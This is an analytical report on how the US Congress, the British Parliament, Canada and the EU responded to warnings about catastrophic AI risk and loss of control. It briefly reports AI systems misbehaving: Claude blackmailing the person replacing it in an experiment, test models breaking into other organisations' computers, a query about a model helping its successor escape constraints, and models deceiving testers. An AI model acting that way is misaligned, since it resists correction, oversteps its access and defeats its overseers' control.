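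She says that 80 to 85% of them were only somewhat familiar with AI, and that their small staffs had no time to research it. One staff member told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" A parliamentarian assured her that if a company was building something too dangerous, its board would stop it.

García Martínez found that she got nowhere by just telling people that AI could cause extinction, because they asked how, and she had no particular authority to convince them. She did better when she handed legislators the 2023 statement with its list of names and explained who Hinton and Bengio were. Some were surprised or uneasy to find the people building the technology on the list. She explained the reasons for the concern only after that, with as little jargon as possible and with arguments that a politician could repeat to constituents.

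Some replied that chief executives were exaggerating the power of AI to attract investors. She answered that independent scientists were giving the same warning, that Hinton had left Google, and that some employees had been willing to give up millions of dollars in shares. These sources follow the same order as the invented likelihood ratios, from the executive with something to gain to the person who gives something up to speak. Her answer is a reasonable response to the charge of insincerity, but it doesn't address the possibility that all these people are relying on the same mistaken argument.

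She is an advocate describing her own work, and she wrote the account to help others do the same. The people she briefed had agreed to a meeting, so they were probably more open to the subject than those who ignored her emails. Unlike Zelizer, she didn't randomly assign who was briefed, and she changed her pitch as she went along. The briefings also included opinion polls, newspaper articles and comparisons with bridges and medicines, so we can't tell how much the list of names contributed. She points out that legislators are polite and that their compliments mean little unless they also do something, which is useful to remember when judging any such campaign.

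Voters and journalists can hold a politician to a signed statement, but signing one is much less politically risky than voting against a party leader or a large employer. In a later assessment, lgonza and a co-author are enthusiastic about how quickly the British campaign collected signatures, but concede that its effect on enacted policy remains to be seen. Both belong to a group that works with ControlAI, a conflict of interest they declare.

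In the United States, ControlAI says it has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and staff since mid-2025. The May 2026 assessment gives a more detailed count of 18 members, plus staff at more than 90 congressional offices. The staff meetings could matter more than they seem to, because Zelizer found that assistants passed on much of the information in the offices where he worked. But an assistant can't cosponsor a bill, and ControlAI is asking for something far more controversial than help for veterans.

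## Has Congress moved towards the researchers' view?

Congress gives catastrophic AI risk far more attention than it did in 2023, and some members of both parties now describe the danger much as worried researchers do. They have not agreed on a remedy, and by early December 2026 Congress had passed no law to keep advanced AI under human control.

Members of Congress can come to share researchers' expectations about AI without sharing their views on policy. In June 2025 Representative Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, told a House committee that the first country to build superintelligence would probably be the superpower of the century. He wanted more electricity so that the United States could build it first. Torres agreed with many researchers about how powerful AI might become, but he drew nearly the opposite conclusion from those who want to stop its development.

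### The doomsday forum and the 2024 road map

On 6 December 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, invited researchers and executives to a private forum called "Risk, Alignment, and Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios", one of nine he held on AI that autumn. The guests included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had both warned about losing control of AI, and Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and investor who finds talk of extinction far-fetched. Senate leaders had therefore heard both sides of the argument less than a year after most of the public first heard of ChatGPT.

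Schumer and three other senators published a policy road map for AI in May 2024. According to Roll Call's *Downplaying AI’s existential risks is a fatal error, some say*, the road map and its associated material mentioned existential risk just once, in a note that some participants in one briefing were "quite concerned" about severe harm and others were more optimistic. The road map did ask committees to work out when developers should have to test a model before releasing it. Researchers who worry about catastrophic risk want such tests too, but a senator could support them for ordinary reasons, such as finding security flaws.

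Roll Call suggests that the risk may have received so little space because parts of the industry considered it overblown. An IBM executive had said at one of Schumer's briefings that AI was not an existential risk and that the country didn't need a licensing system. But the heads of several other companies had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, so senators were getting conflicting advice from the industry.

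A few members wanted to go further. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat with a degree in computer science, had signed the statement on extinction. In April 2024 Senator Mitt Romney and three colleagues proposed federal oversight of the largest models to guard against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats, most of which are forms of misuse. Romney didn't expect a law that year "because we move as slow as molasses", and he left the Senate the following January.

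### Loss of control in a hearing about China

Torres was speaking at a hearing called "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House select committee on competition with China, opened it by comparing AI to the space race and describing a new Cold War. Most of the questions were about chip smuggling, export controls, energy and Chinese espionage.

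But the transcript, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), also has four of the fourteen members who spoke worrying about AI systems that act against people. Two were Democrats and two were Republicans:

- Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix* in which people fight a machine army. He announced a bill to require developers to align AGI with human values.
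- Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked about an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude tried to blackmail the person who was about to replace it. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told him not to worry, because companies publish this kind of research. Dunn said he wasn't sure he felt "a lot better".
- Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether any country, including the United States, could lose control of an AI system that the whole world would then have to contend with.
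- Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked about AI that does its own research and writes its own rules. He agreed with a witness that this was a critical red line.

The witness was Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who works for an advocacy group, the AI Policy Network. Beall told the committee that the United States was in two races. One was with China, for commercial and military advantage. The other, which he called "humanity against time", was towards superintelligence. He asked Congress for a classified programme to test for loss of control, and for narrow talks with China if uncontrollable systems seemed close.

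Members mostly treated the second race as if it were the first. Krishnamoorthi went straight from *The Matrix* to China's push to dominate AGI, and Moran finished by saying that "we have to win this race". Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of many of these committee members", then asked whether too much emphasis on safety would slow the country down. Clark also encouraged this view when he said of the blackmail problem, "We can manage this at home, but we can't manage this in China."

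This committee exists to deal with China, so its members had good reason to connect every danger to Beijing and might have put a different danger first elsewhere. Still, the hearing shows how Congress can take up the researchers' diagnosis without their remedies. If the main danger is a Chinese system that escapes control, building a better American one first may seem like a precaution. Even Clark, who expected extremely powerful systems by the end of 2026 or early 2027, was cautious about compulsory rules. When Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked whether the government should require outside checks for some high-risk uses of AI, Clark thought it was too early because nobody had yet agreed on the tests.

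### A count of members who take AGI seriously

*What Washington Says About AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, covers every member of Congress. Its author had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 search the web for the members' public statements on AI. OpenAI's GPT-4o then scored each member on how seriously they took AGI, how much they worried about existential risk and how much they saw AI as a contest with China. The author compared these scores with ratings of the members' political ideology.

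The post lists only 21 members, roughly 4% of Congress, who appeared to take AGI seriously. The table sorts them using the author's short descriptions, and counts members as concerned about safety even if they were described as only "somewhat" or "maybe" concerned.

| | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take AGI seriously | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Of these, concerned about safety | 9 | 4 | 1 |
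| Of these, concerned mainly or only about China | 1 | 6 | 0 |

Democrats and Republicans were equally likely to believe that very powerful AI was coming, but they disagreed about why that was a problem. In the wider data, too, most of the members with the highest scores for existential risk were Democrats. Most members who discussed AI mentioned China, and the most conservative were more likely to discuss only China.

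These numbers are rough. Claude found no substantial quotes about AI from 151 members, who may have had unpublished opinions. The author checked some of the quotations and scores and found few errors, but called the scores noisy and did not report how often a human reader would have agreed with them. Some entries are based on little evidence, such as Tokuda's, which relies on "very limited public statements". One commenter who works in politics noted that a member can express concern about a problem and then vote against every bill that addresses it.

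This work predates September 2026, so it is a useful baseline for what happened then. The list includes Sanders, Hawley, Blumenthal, Lieu and Moran, who all sponsored bills that Congress was discussing that month. At least at first, the September warnings seem to have done more to give existing advocates a larger audience than to create new advocates.

### Two meetings in the spring of 2026

The organisers of a congressional meeting can strongly influence which risks come up. On 3 March 2026 a Senate commerce subcommittee held a hearing called "Less Hype, More Help: AI That Improves Safety, Productivity, and Care". "Safety" here meant patient and worker safety. Legis1's *Senate Commerce Panel Pitches AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat* (2026) describes the hearing as a deliberate move away from doomsday scenarios. Three of the four witnesses came from companies that sell AI products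 or robots, and the fourth came from the Brookings Institution.

One witness, from the medical company Rad AI, estimated that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable 800,000 Americans a year. If AI can prevent many of these errors, delaying it will also lead to deaths, and anyone who proposes a pause has to answer that argument. Legis1 concluded that this Congress intended to treat AI mainly as a way to speed up economic growth, which is a lot to infer from one subcommittee whose chairman controlled the witness list.

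Six weeks later, members of a House oversight subcommittee held a roundtable on "Artificial Intelligence and American Power". According to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026), they started with familiar subjects. James Walkinshaw worried about federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots, William Timmons about fake pornography, and Yassamin Ansari about AI's energy use and its role in the war with Iran. John McGuire feared that a model might refuse, on moral grounds, to let American forces take lethal action. An officer would see such a refusal as a loss of control, though some researchers might welcome it.

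Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether the country "might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, answered, "I don't think it's going to kill us," but he wanted the government to fund serious safety research. Many members also worried about Anthropic's new model Mythos, which the company was keeping from the general public because of its hacking abilities.

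Both meetings took place under Republican majorities, so the party in charge doesn't explain the difference, but the witnesses and the format may. Members could raise whatever bothered them at the roundtable, and at least one Republican who had said little about superintelligence was evidently thinking about extinction. But a roundtable doesn't produce a bill, and most of the worries raised at this one were still about harms that had already happened.

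### The warnings of September 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models they were testing had broken into other organisations' computer systems. On 10 August, 19 House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to schedule public hearings with the chief executives of the largest AI companies. They wrote that the incidents might be "the canary in the coal mine" and that Congress had to act before one led to "a much larger catastrophe" (Casar, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026). They also warned that AI could displace millions of workers. Like Sanders, they had added loss of control to their existing concerns about jobs.

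House Democrats also sent OpenAI 23 questions, including whether a model had left instructions to help the next model escape its constraints (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*). That question comes directly from the researchers' argument about AI systems that resist correction, and is far more specific than anything Congress asked OpenAI in 2023.

On 3 September Sanders announced that he and Greg Casar, the chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, would introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* calls him the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. He announced the bill five days before the month's best-known warning, so he wasn't responding to it.

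That warning came from Jacob Coxon on 8 September. He had worked at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic, and he gave up his equity when he resigned, so his warning cost him more than a speech costs an executive. He wrote on X that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Two former colleagues who still worked at Anthropic backed him up. Evan Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!", and Samuel Marks wrote that extinction could happen in the next few years. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed within hours.

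*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members of Congress soon called for urgent action. Most were Democrats, but a handful were Republicans, including Anna Paulina Luna of Florida, who wanted a special session on AI. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries said on 13 September that lawmakers needed to "act urgently".

A member can call for action without accepting Coxon's diagnosis. On 14 September Schumer demanded a classified briefing for all senators. According to eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026), he wanted it to cover the testing of advanced models, China's access to chips and the threat of cyberattacks on infrastructure. Only the first is closely related to losing control of AI. One senior Democrat on a House committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who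 made such extreme predictions usually damaged their credibility.

Many more members spoke up in September than in August, but the timing makes it hard to say how much Coxon influenced them. Members had known about the security incidents for weeks, though much of Congress was away in August, and Amodei's essay followed within days of the resignation. Any of these could explain the increase.

### Shutdown switches and a ban on superintelligence

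Congress did not lack proposals. Members had introduced dozens of AI bills, some to regulate the industry and others to help it grow, as Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, notes. Six proposals dealt most directly with the dangers in the September warnings:

| Proposal | Main sponsors | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley (Republican), Blumenthal (Democrat) | Require federal testing of the most advanced systems |
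| Kill switch bill | Lieu (Democrat), Moran (Republican) | Require developers to build in a way for people to shut systems down |
| FRONTIER Act | Trahan (Democrat), Obernolte (Republican) | Set comprehensive federal rules for AI |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Kennedy (Republican) | Require a kill switch that the company controls |
| Bill on "rogue" AI agents | Lawler (Republican), Gottheimer (Democrat) | Set standards for identifying, monitoring and cutting off AI agents on a network |
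| Superintelligence ban | Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until new rules are in place |

The kill switch was the most popular idea, because it seemed simple and wouldn't stop anyone from building anything. Jimmy Patronis, a Florida Republican who doubted that Congress had the expertise to regulate AI, still said the technology "needs a kill switch". Lieu told CNN that if people couldn't turn off a system that went rogue, they might as well go to an island in the South Pacific and wait for the apocalypse.

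A switch would help only if someone knew when to use it and the system could not bypass it. Casar and his colleagues wrote that Anthropic had failed to detect its models' attacks for months. Even a working switch would have been useless during that time. The researchers who worry most also expect a very capable system to behave well until people can no longer shut it down. Legally requiring a switch might still be worthwhile for weaker systems, and it could stop companies from designing products that nobody can turn off.

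Sanders and Casar went much further with the bill they presented on 23 September. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would ban AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or could destroy humanity. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would write safety rules, and companies would have to submit their plans before developing an advanced system and get approval before releasing it. The government would also have to seek international agreements on a ban.

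The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive people or modify their own functions. Unless the final definition sets a high threshold, the ban could cover products already on sale. Companies have been unable to rule out that existing models would help novices make biological weapons, and models have deceived people in safety tests. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI, and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs.

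Researchers disagree among themselves about remedies, so it's hard to measure whether Congress has moved towards their view. Sanders went further than many of the experts whose warnings worried him. Amodei wanted companies to slow down, which is much less than a permanent ban. When Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2023, slightly more were hopeful about faster progress than about slower progress. Even the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on these risks, wanted "a more measured approach", though he praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously.

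### Republican doubts and the recess

Many Republicans did not trust the people giving the warnings. *Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings* (Prior, 2026) quotes Troy Downing, a Montana Republican and former research scientist, as saying that any executive "crying gloom and doom" could stop the work at their own company, so there had to be "something else going on". Brad Knott of North Carolina suspected, much as the FTC chairman did, that big companies were using government to suppress competition.

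Downing's point about executives is fair, but a company that stops alone may lose its lead to a rival, which is why Amodei addressed the whole industry. The charge is much weaker against Coxon, who had no company left to protect. He could have been sincere and wrong, and the sceptics would have had a stronger case if they had focused on that possibility.

President Trump went further than they did, calling the idea of AI destroying humanity "a HOAX" on 14 September and writing that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The Pentagon's technology chief had dismissed similar fears a few days earlier. At the United Nations on 22 September, Trump adopted the researchers' term "superintelligence" but left out their fears about it. He said he would use the word because "artificial" made the technology sound fake, and that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

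Other Republicans disagreed with him. Jay Obernolte of California, who chaired the House task force on AI, wanted Congress to act before "a Chernobyl moment". He thought Trump was objecting to excessive regulation, not to all oversight. Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their bill, writing that the summer's incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage AI agents could do (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

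Johnson controlled what the House voted on. He told CNN that if Congress rushed into regulation, "we will lose the race to China". He preferred to have members meet AI executives, and he planned a vote only on a narrow data-centre bill. On 16 September, the day before the House was due to leave until after the elections, 107 Democrats asked him to cancel the recess and hold votes on AI safeguards (Stan, 2026, *Action, not vacation*). Johnson signalled the same day that the recess would go ahead.

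About half of House Democrats signed that letter, compared with 19 for the August letter. The increase probably overstates how many had changed their minds about AI, because the election was seven weeks away and Democrats risked little by accusing Republicans of going on holiday during a crisis.

The Senate came slightly closer to a decision. On 16 September John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked for unanimous consent to pass his kill switch bill, a procedure that passes a bill without a recorded vote unless a senator objects. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected (Touchberry, 2026, *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*). *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that Kennedy had chosen a modest bill because he thought anything larger "would be impossible" before the elections. Because there was no vote, nobody knows how many of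 the other 98 senators would have supported him.

### The elections and the select committee

On 3 November Democrats won control of both chambers, starting in January 2027. Mesa (2026) writes in *Democrats’ AI Dilemma* that the party had relied on scepticism about AI in its campaign. Sanders told CNN that AI had become "a major campaign issue all over the country".

Neither statement shows that voters were thinking about extinction. The law firm WilmerHale (2026) found in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that people blamed on data centres. Transformer (2026), a publication about AI politics, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. The election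 may therefore help people who fear a catastrophe, even though most voters had other worries.

In September many Democrats had promised to deal with AI if they won. One idea was a select committee, a temporary committee that a chamber sets up for a particular subject. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona proposed a bipartisan one, and Lieu had privately suggested the same thing to House leaders. Supporters wanted one committee to cover a subject that was split among committees on defence, jobs, energy and consumer protection. Some members objected that it would take work from the committees they already sat on. The senior Democrat who thought Coxon was wrong supported the plan because the new committee could learn about AI "for me".

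In November the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, called for a joint congressional committee. Its case rested on the danger of automated AI research, in which AI systems help build their successors. Moran had asked about the same danger in the China hearing 17 months earlier, so by then a mainstream Democratic think tank and a conservative Texan agreed on at least part of the problem.

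A select committee could hold hearings on loss of control without having to connect it to China or health care, but it might not be able to do much more. The House gave its select committee on China no power to send bills to the floor. Select committees can also be short-lived, because a new majority can end them. House Democrats created one on global warming in 2007, and Republicans closed it in 2011.

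Jeffries, whom Democrats nominated for speaker on 18 November, had not decided in September whether to support the idea. One of his staff had built an AI program that recommended that month that he pursue hearings "rather than a bill" and avoid echoing Coxon because of Anthropic's donations to Democrats. His office told reporters that he hadn't known about the program or used its material, so its advice is poor evidence of what he thought.

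The latest news is mixed. On 2 December Representative Shontel Brown, an Ohio Democrat, used a House hearing on AI to ask about Trump's involvement in a scandal over the chipmaker Nvidia. Her office's summary, *Brown in AI Hearing* (2026), emphasises cybersecurity and protections for workers and communities. Brown had also asked about workers at the China hearing in 2025, and the September warnings do not seem to have changed her main concern. Two days later the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) described Democrats as looking past the scandal to the larger dangers. Bills on subjects from copyright to kill switches were still waiting in committee, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026).

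### From statements to laws

The number of members involved shrinks with each step from speaking to legislating, and the party balance changes too.

| Step | What happened | Party balance |
|---|---|---|
| Public statements | Dozens of members called for urgent action | Mostly Democrats, with a handful of Republicans |
| Letters to the Speaker | 19 signatures in August, 107 in September | All Democrats |
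| Sponsoring bills | Six main proposals on control, testing or a ban | Four had a sponsor from each party |
| Voting | One request to pass a bill without a vote, which failed | A Republican asked and a Republican objected |
| Enacting | No law that restricts the development of advanced AI | None |

Democrats spoke up more and signed more of the letters, but the bills were much more bipartisan. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so recruiting a cosponsor from the other party was good strategy as well as a sign of agreement. Touchberry (2026), in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*, reports that Democrats generally wanted stricter rules than Republicans, and that members disagreed widely within both parties. Moran sponsored a kill switch bill and also wrote that "we need AI to flourish". The Democrats include both Casar and the committee member who thought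 Coxon was wrong.

The closest Congress has come to enacting a measure is a section of the December 2025 defence act, which required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on AGI but put no limits on the companies trying to build it. From January, Democrats will be able to hold hearings and floor votes without Johnson's permission, but a new law will still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override his veto.

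### Which theory fits the September episode?

Kingdon's multiple streams framework best explains why Congress did not act in September. The security incidents and resignations supplied a problem, and members had written solutions before the warnings came. "We have legislative proposals ready," Lori Trahan said. "We just need the willpower to move them forward." But the political conditions were missing, because the president and the Speaker were opposed and the House was about to leave. The limited policy window led to letters and press conferences but no law.

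The summer's incidents also fit the framework well as a substitute for a disaster, because they were small, real and easy to describe. But the framework is easy to fit to events after they happen, so this fit is weaker evidence for it than it seems.

Punctuated equilibrium theory better explains how the subject spread. At the start of 2026, specialists such as Lieu and Blumenthal did much of the talking about losing control of AI. By mid-September, party leaders were demanding briefings, new groups of members were forming, and senators were proposing a new committee. This is how Baumgartner and Jones describe an issue that breaks out of its policy subsystem. Their theory can't yet establish whether September was the start of a lasting change or a brief disturbance that the system absorbed.

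Downs would have expected the alarm to fade once people learned what they would have to give up for a solution. There are hints of this in December, when the Nvidia scandal was competing for the same members' time, but three months is too short to tell. Congress has also barely begun to consider these tradeoffs. The most popular proposal was a switch that companies would hold themselves, and few members have had to say publicly how much economic growth, or how much of a lead over China, they would give up to make a catastrophe less likely.

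## Is the gap the same outside the United States?

In Britain and Canada, as in the United States, legislators have been quicker to repeat researchers' warnings about AI than to turn them into law. The European Union is the main exception. Since August 2025 it has required developers of the most powerful models to assess the risk of large-scale harm. Some obstacles are specific to Washington, such as a president who calls the danger a hoax, but the fear that a rival will build the technology first is more widespread.

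### Britain's change of approach in 2023

On 29 March 2023 the British government published a white paper that left existing regulators to deal with AI in their own sectors. *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom* (2023) quotes its ambition to make the country an "AI superpower". Seven months later the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, hosted an international summit at Bletchley Park that put long-term risks at the forefront of the debate about AI safety, according to CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*.

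Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, finds that the British government changed its approach in response to a perceived crisis that people framed as a threat to humanity. The history of what is now the AI Security Institute fits her account. In April 2023 the government announced £100 million for a taskforce to build up Britain's own AI capability. By the autumn this was the Frontier AI Taskforce, which Computer Weekly says focused particularly on systems that pose significant risks to public safety and global security. It soon became the AI Safety Institute, and was later renamed the AI Security Institute.

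The sequence of events doesn't prove that talk of extinction caused the change. Sunak wanted Britain to be a leader in AI anyway, and he could organise a safety summit without a British company to rival OpenAI. He had also met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that May.

At a Royal Society event before the summit, expert panellists said the new emphasis took attention away from harms that were already happening. Cheung made a similar argument in a 2024 essay, *Regulating Generative AI Threats and Social Commons in the Public Interest*, so she is not a neutral observer of the shift she describes.

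The British government adopted much of the researchers' diagnosis but didn't propose a law. In 2024 Sunak rejected a ban or a pause because regulation could stifle innovators, and added, "It's why we are not legislating," according to OpenUK (2024). Labour won the election that July and promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models. In a June 2026 debate transcribed by Westminster Brief, a Labour peer was still asking why the government had dropped the promise.

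### Two debates in the House of Lords

On 8 January 2026 Lord Fairfax, a Conservative, opened a Lords debate by citing a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic security service, that AI systems might evade human control. According to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026), Fairfax called on the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain, and champion an international agreement to prohibit it.

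Other peers raised different concerns in the debate. Baroness Kidron talked about Britain's dependence on American technology companies, and Baroness Bennett talked about power cuts and flood forecasts. Lord Leong, replying for the government, said that most AI should be regulated at the point of use. Under this approach, a hospital regulator can check a diagnostic tool, but nobody is responsible for checking the general model behind it before its release.

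Three weeks later Lord Hunt, a Labour peer, asked whether the government would propose an international moratorium on superintelligence. Ten peers spoke before the minister replied. By a rough count of the speeches on Parallel Parliament, five favoured a moratorium or ban and five thought it impossible, unenforceable or unwise, though hardly anyone dismissed the danger.

Lord Markham, a Conservative, accepted that the risk might be significant but worried that North Korea or al-Qaeda would build superintelligence first. His argument resembles the one made in Congress about China. He also said that such a system would be easier to hide than a nuclear weapon. This is doubtful, because training the most advanced models takes huge data centres full of scarce chips. Lord Goldsmith had pointed to those chips in the first debate as a possible means of control.

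The debates are weaker evidence of independent concern than the number of speakers suggests, because three of the speakers had support from the same campaign group. ControlAI helped Fairfax prepare his speech, and Hunt and Baroness Foster thanked it for its support. Two speakers in the second debate also cited the same remark by the head of Google DeepMind about supporting a pause.

Some of the evidence was also cited in Parliament without its qualifications. Lord Strasburger said that a majority of AI researchers in a 2022 survey had put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more. That could be true of only one version of the AI Impacts survey question, because the other had a median answer of 5%.

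### What the signatures changed

More than 100 British parliamentarians have backed ControlAI's campaign. Andrea (2026), writing for ControlAI on the forum LessWrong, says that about half of the British lawmakers the group briefs go on to support the campaign, compared with the one in three its adviser reported in 2025. The two Houses have well over 1,300 members, so fewer than one in ten have backed it.

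The campaign has clearly affected what Parliament discusses. Andrea credits it with both Lords debates and says that one supporter proposed an amendment about superintelligence to a cybersecurity bill. The House of Commons moved more slowly. Davies (2026) announced its first debate on the subject only on 18 November 2026, in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*. Mansfield (2026) reports in *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate* that Lake, a Welsh nationalist, wanted the government to restrict superintelligent AI and seek an international agreement.

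Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, had already introduced a bill on 8 September to prohibit the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence. Jacob Coxon gave his warning in the United States the same day, but Sobel was probably not responding to him, because MPs have to book time for such bills in advance. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill. The government refused (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

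Sobel also chairs Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which called for a different AI bill on 14 September, within a week of his proposal for a law against a possible catastrophe. The committee's bill would address more familiar harms. In its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), Sobel asked for a single AI regulator and for people to know when AI is used in decisions about them.

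Burnham promised to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to develop a global code on AI's benefits and risks. The signatories had asked him to use the presidency for an international agreement, so they may have had some influence. But such a code is much less than the ban they wanted, and a new prime minister might have chosen AI as a theme without their letter.

Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said there was no point in a bill "for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the data centres and energy to build it and because copyright law prevented companies from training such models. A lawyer quoted in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) said this overstated copyright law. Copyright owners can sue a developer who copies their work without permission,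 but a developer who buys licences can train a model of any power.

The signatures had therefore changed the parliamentary agenda and perhaps Burnham's diplomacy, but they had not led to the binding rules that Labour promised before most of the signatories joined. Unlike Trump, British ministers do not deny the danger. The House of Lords Library notes that the current and previous governments have acknowledged the risk of losing control of AI. The AI Security Institute has tested more than 30 models, and its alignment project is distributing up to £15 million for research on keeping AI under control. But companies give the institute access voluntarily, and a later government could close it without a new law.

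Ministers' reluctance is especially important in Britain because a government with a secure majority in the Commons can usually pass the laws it wants, while a backbench bill rarely becomes law without the government's help. Sobel needs the government to change its mind, rather than 60 votes in a Senate or a president's signature.

### Hearings in Canada

ControlAI used similar methods in Canada with only one member of staff there. Andrea says that its work led to a series of parliamentary hearings on AI risk and superintelligence. The witnesses Andrea lists are:

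- Andrea and a colleague, Samuel, from ControlAI
- Connor Leahy, an AI entrepreneur
- Malo Bourgon, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute
- Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, of the Future of Life Institute
- David Krueger, a computer scientist

Five of these seven work for organisations that want to stop or strictly limit superintelligence. Andrea mentions others, so the full list may be more balanced. Still, campaigners were more prominent in these hearings than in the US Senate's "Oversight of AI" hearings, where companies had a larger share of the witnesses. Neither committee could tell from its witness list how common a view was among researchers.

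Canada is a useful test of whether having famous AI experts in the country is enough to bring about a law. Yoshua Bengio works in Montreal and Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto, and both had been warning about extinction since 2023. Yet a government bill on AI, introduced in 2022, died when Parliament's session ended in January 2025. Evan Solomon, the country's first AI minister, said in June 2025 that Canada would put less emphasis on warnings and regulation. Economic ambition may be part of the reason. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) cites research arguing that Canadian news media avoided controversies about AI because they treated the country's AI industry as a national cause.

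### Catastrophe as a product risk in the European Union

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before most politicians had heard of large language models. The draft regulated AI systems as products and sorted them by use, with strict duties for software that selects job applicants, for example, and few for a spam filter. This worked badly for a model like the one behind ChatGPT, which can do both tasks and thousands of others.

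After ChatGPT came out, legislators added rules for general-purpose models. France, Germany and Italy wanted companies to regulate themselves, partly to protect European developers. The compromise of December 2023 put light duties on most developers and heavier ones on those whose models pose "systemic risk". The heavier rules work in four steps:

1. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. This is a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's executive order.
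2. The developer has two weeks to notify the Commission.
3. It must test the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.
4. If it doesn't, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This power took effect in August 2026.

The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk to cover large-scale harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, with no minimum number of deaths. Its introductory text mentions models that help people develop weapons and models that copy themselves, but also discrimination and disinformation. A legislator could therefore vote for these rules without deciding whether human extinction from AI is plausible.

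A code of practice from July 2025, which explains how developers can comply, is closer to the researchers' concerns. Developers that sign it must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused.

The EU was able to do this partly because it already had a bill in progress when ChatGPT arrived. In Kingdon's terms, the policy stream was ready when the problem appeared. European legislators only had to add a chapter, while Congress would have had to start from nothing. The law is therefore better evidence of good timing than of widespread fear of human extinction in the European Parliament.

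Product law also has gaps when a product is dangerous before anyone sells it. The act generally excludes research and testing on models that have not reached the market. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during testing, so the act might not apply to such an incident unless OpenAI later offered the models in Europe. The act also exempts military uses.

### What officials and newspapers leave out

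In 2026 the head of a French think tank on AI safety published an account of two years of meetings with European and international officials. The account describes a joint submission that about ten civil society groups wrote to an international consultation. Most of the groups had signed a public call for "red lines" on AI, and according to the account they privately took extinction seriously. The submission mentioned "unacceptable risks" but named none, not even cyberattacks. The groups were afraid that officials who disagreed with one risk would reject the whole submission. The think tank declined to sign and sent its own.

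This account comes from one person, who raises money for the kind of advocacy it recommends. Nobody tested a more explicit version, so the groups may have been right about their readers. But if the account is accurate, officials can read a letter from ten organisations without learning what the organisations are worried about. The author admits to something similar, having removed a page about risks from the think tank's own website.

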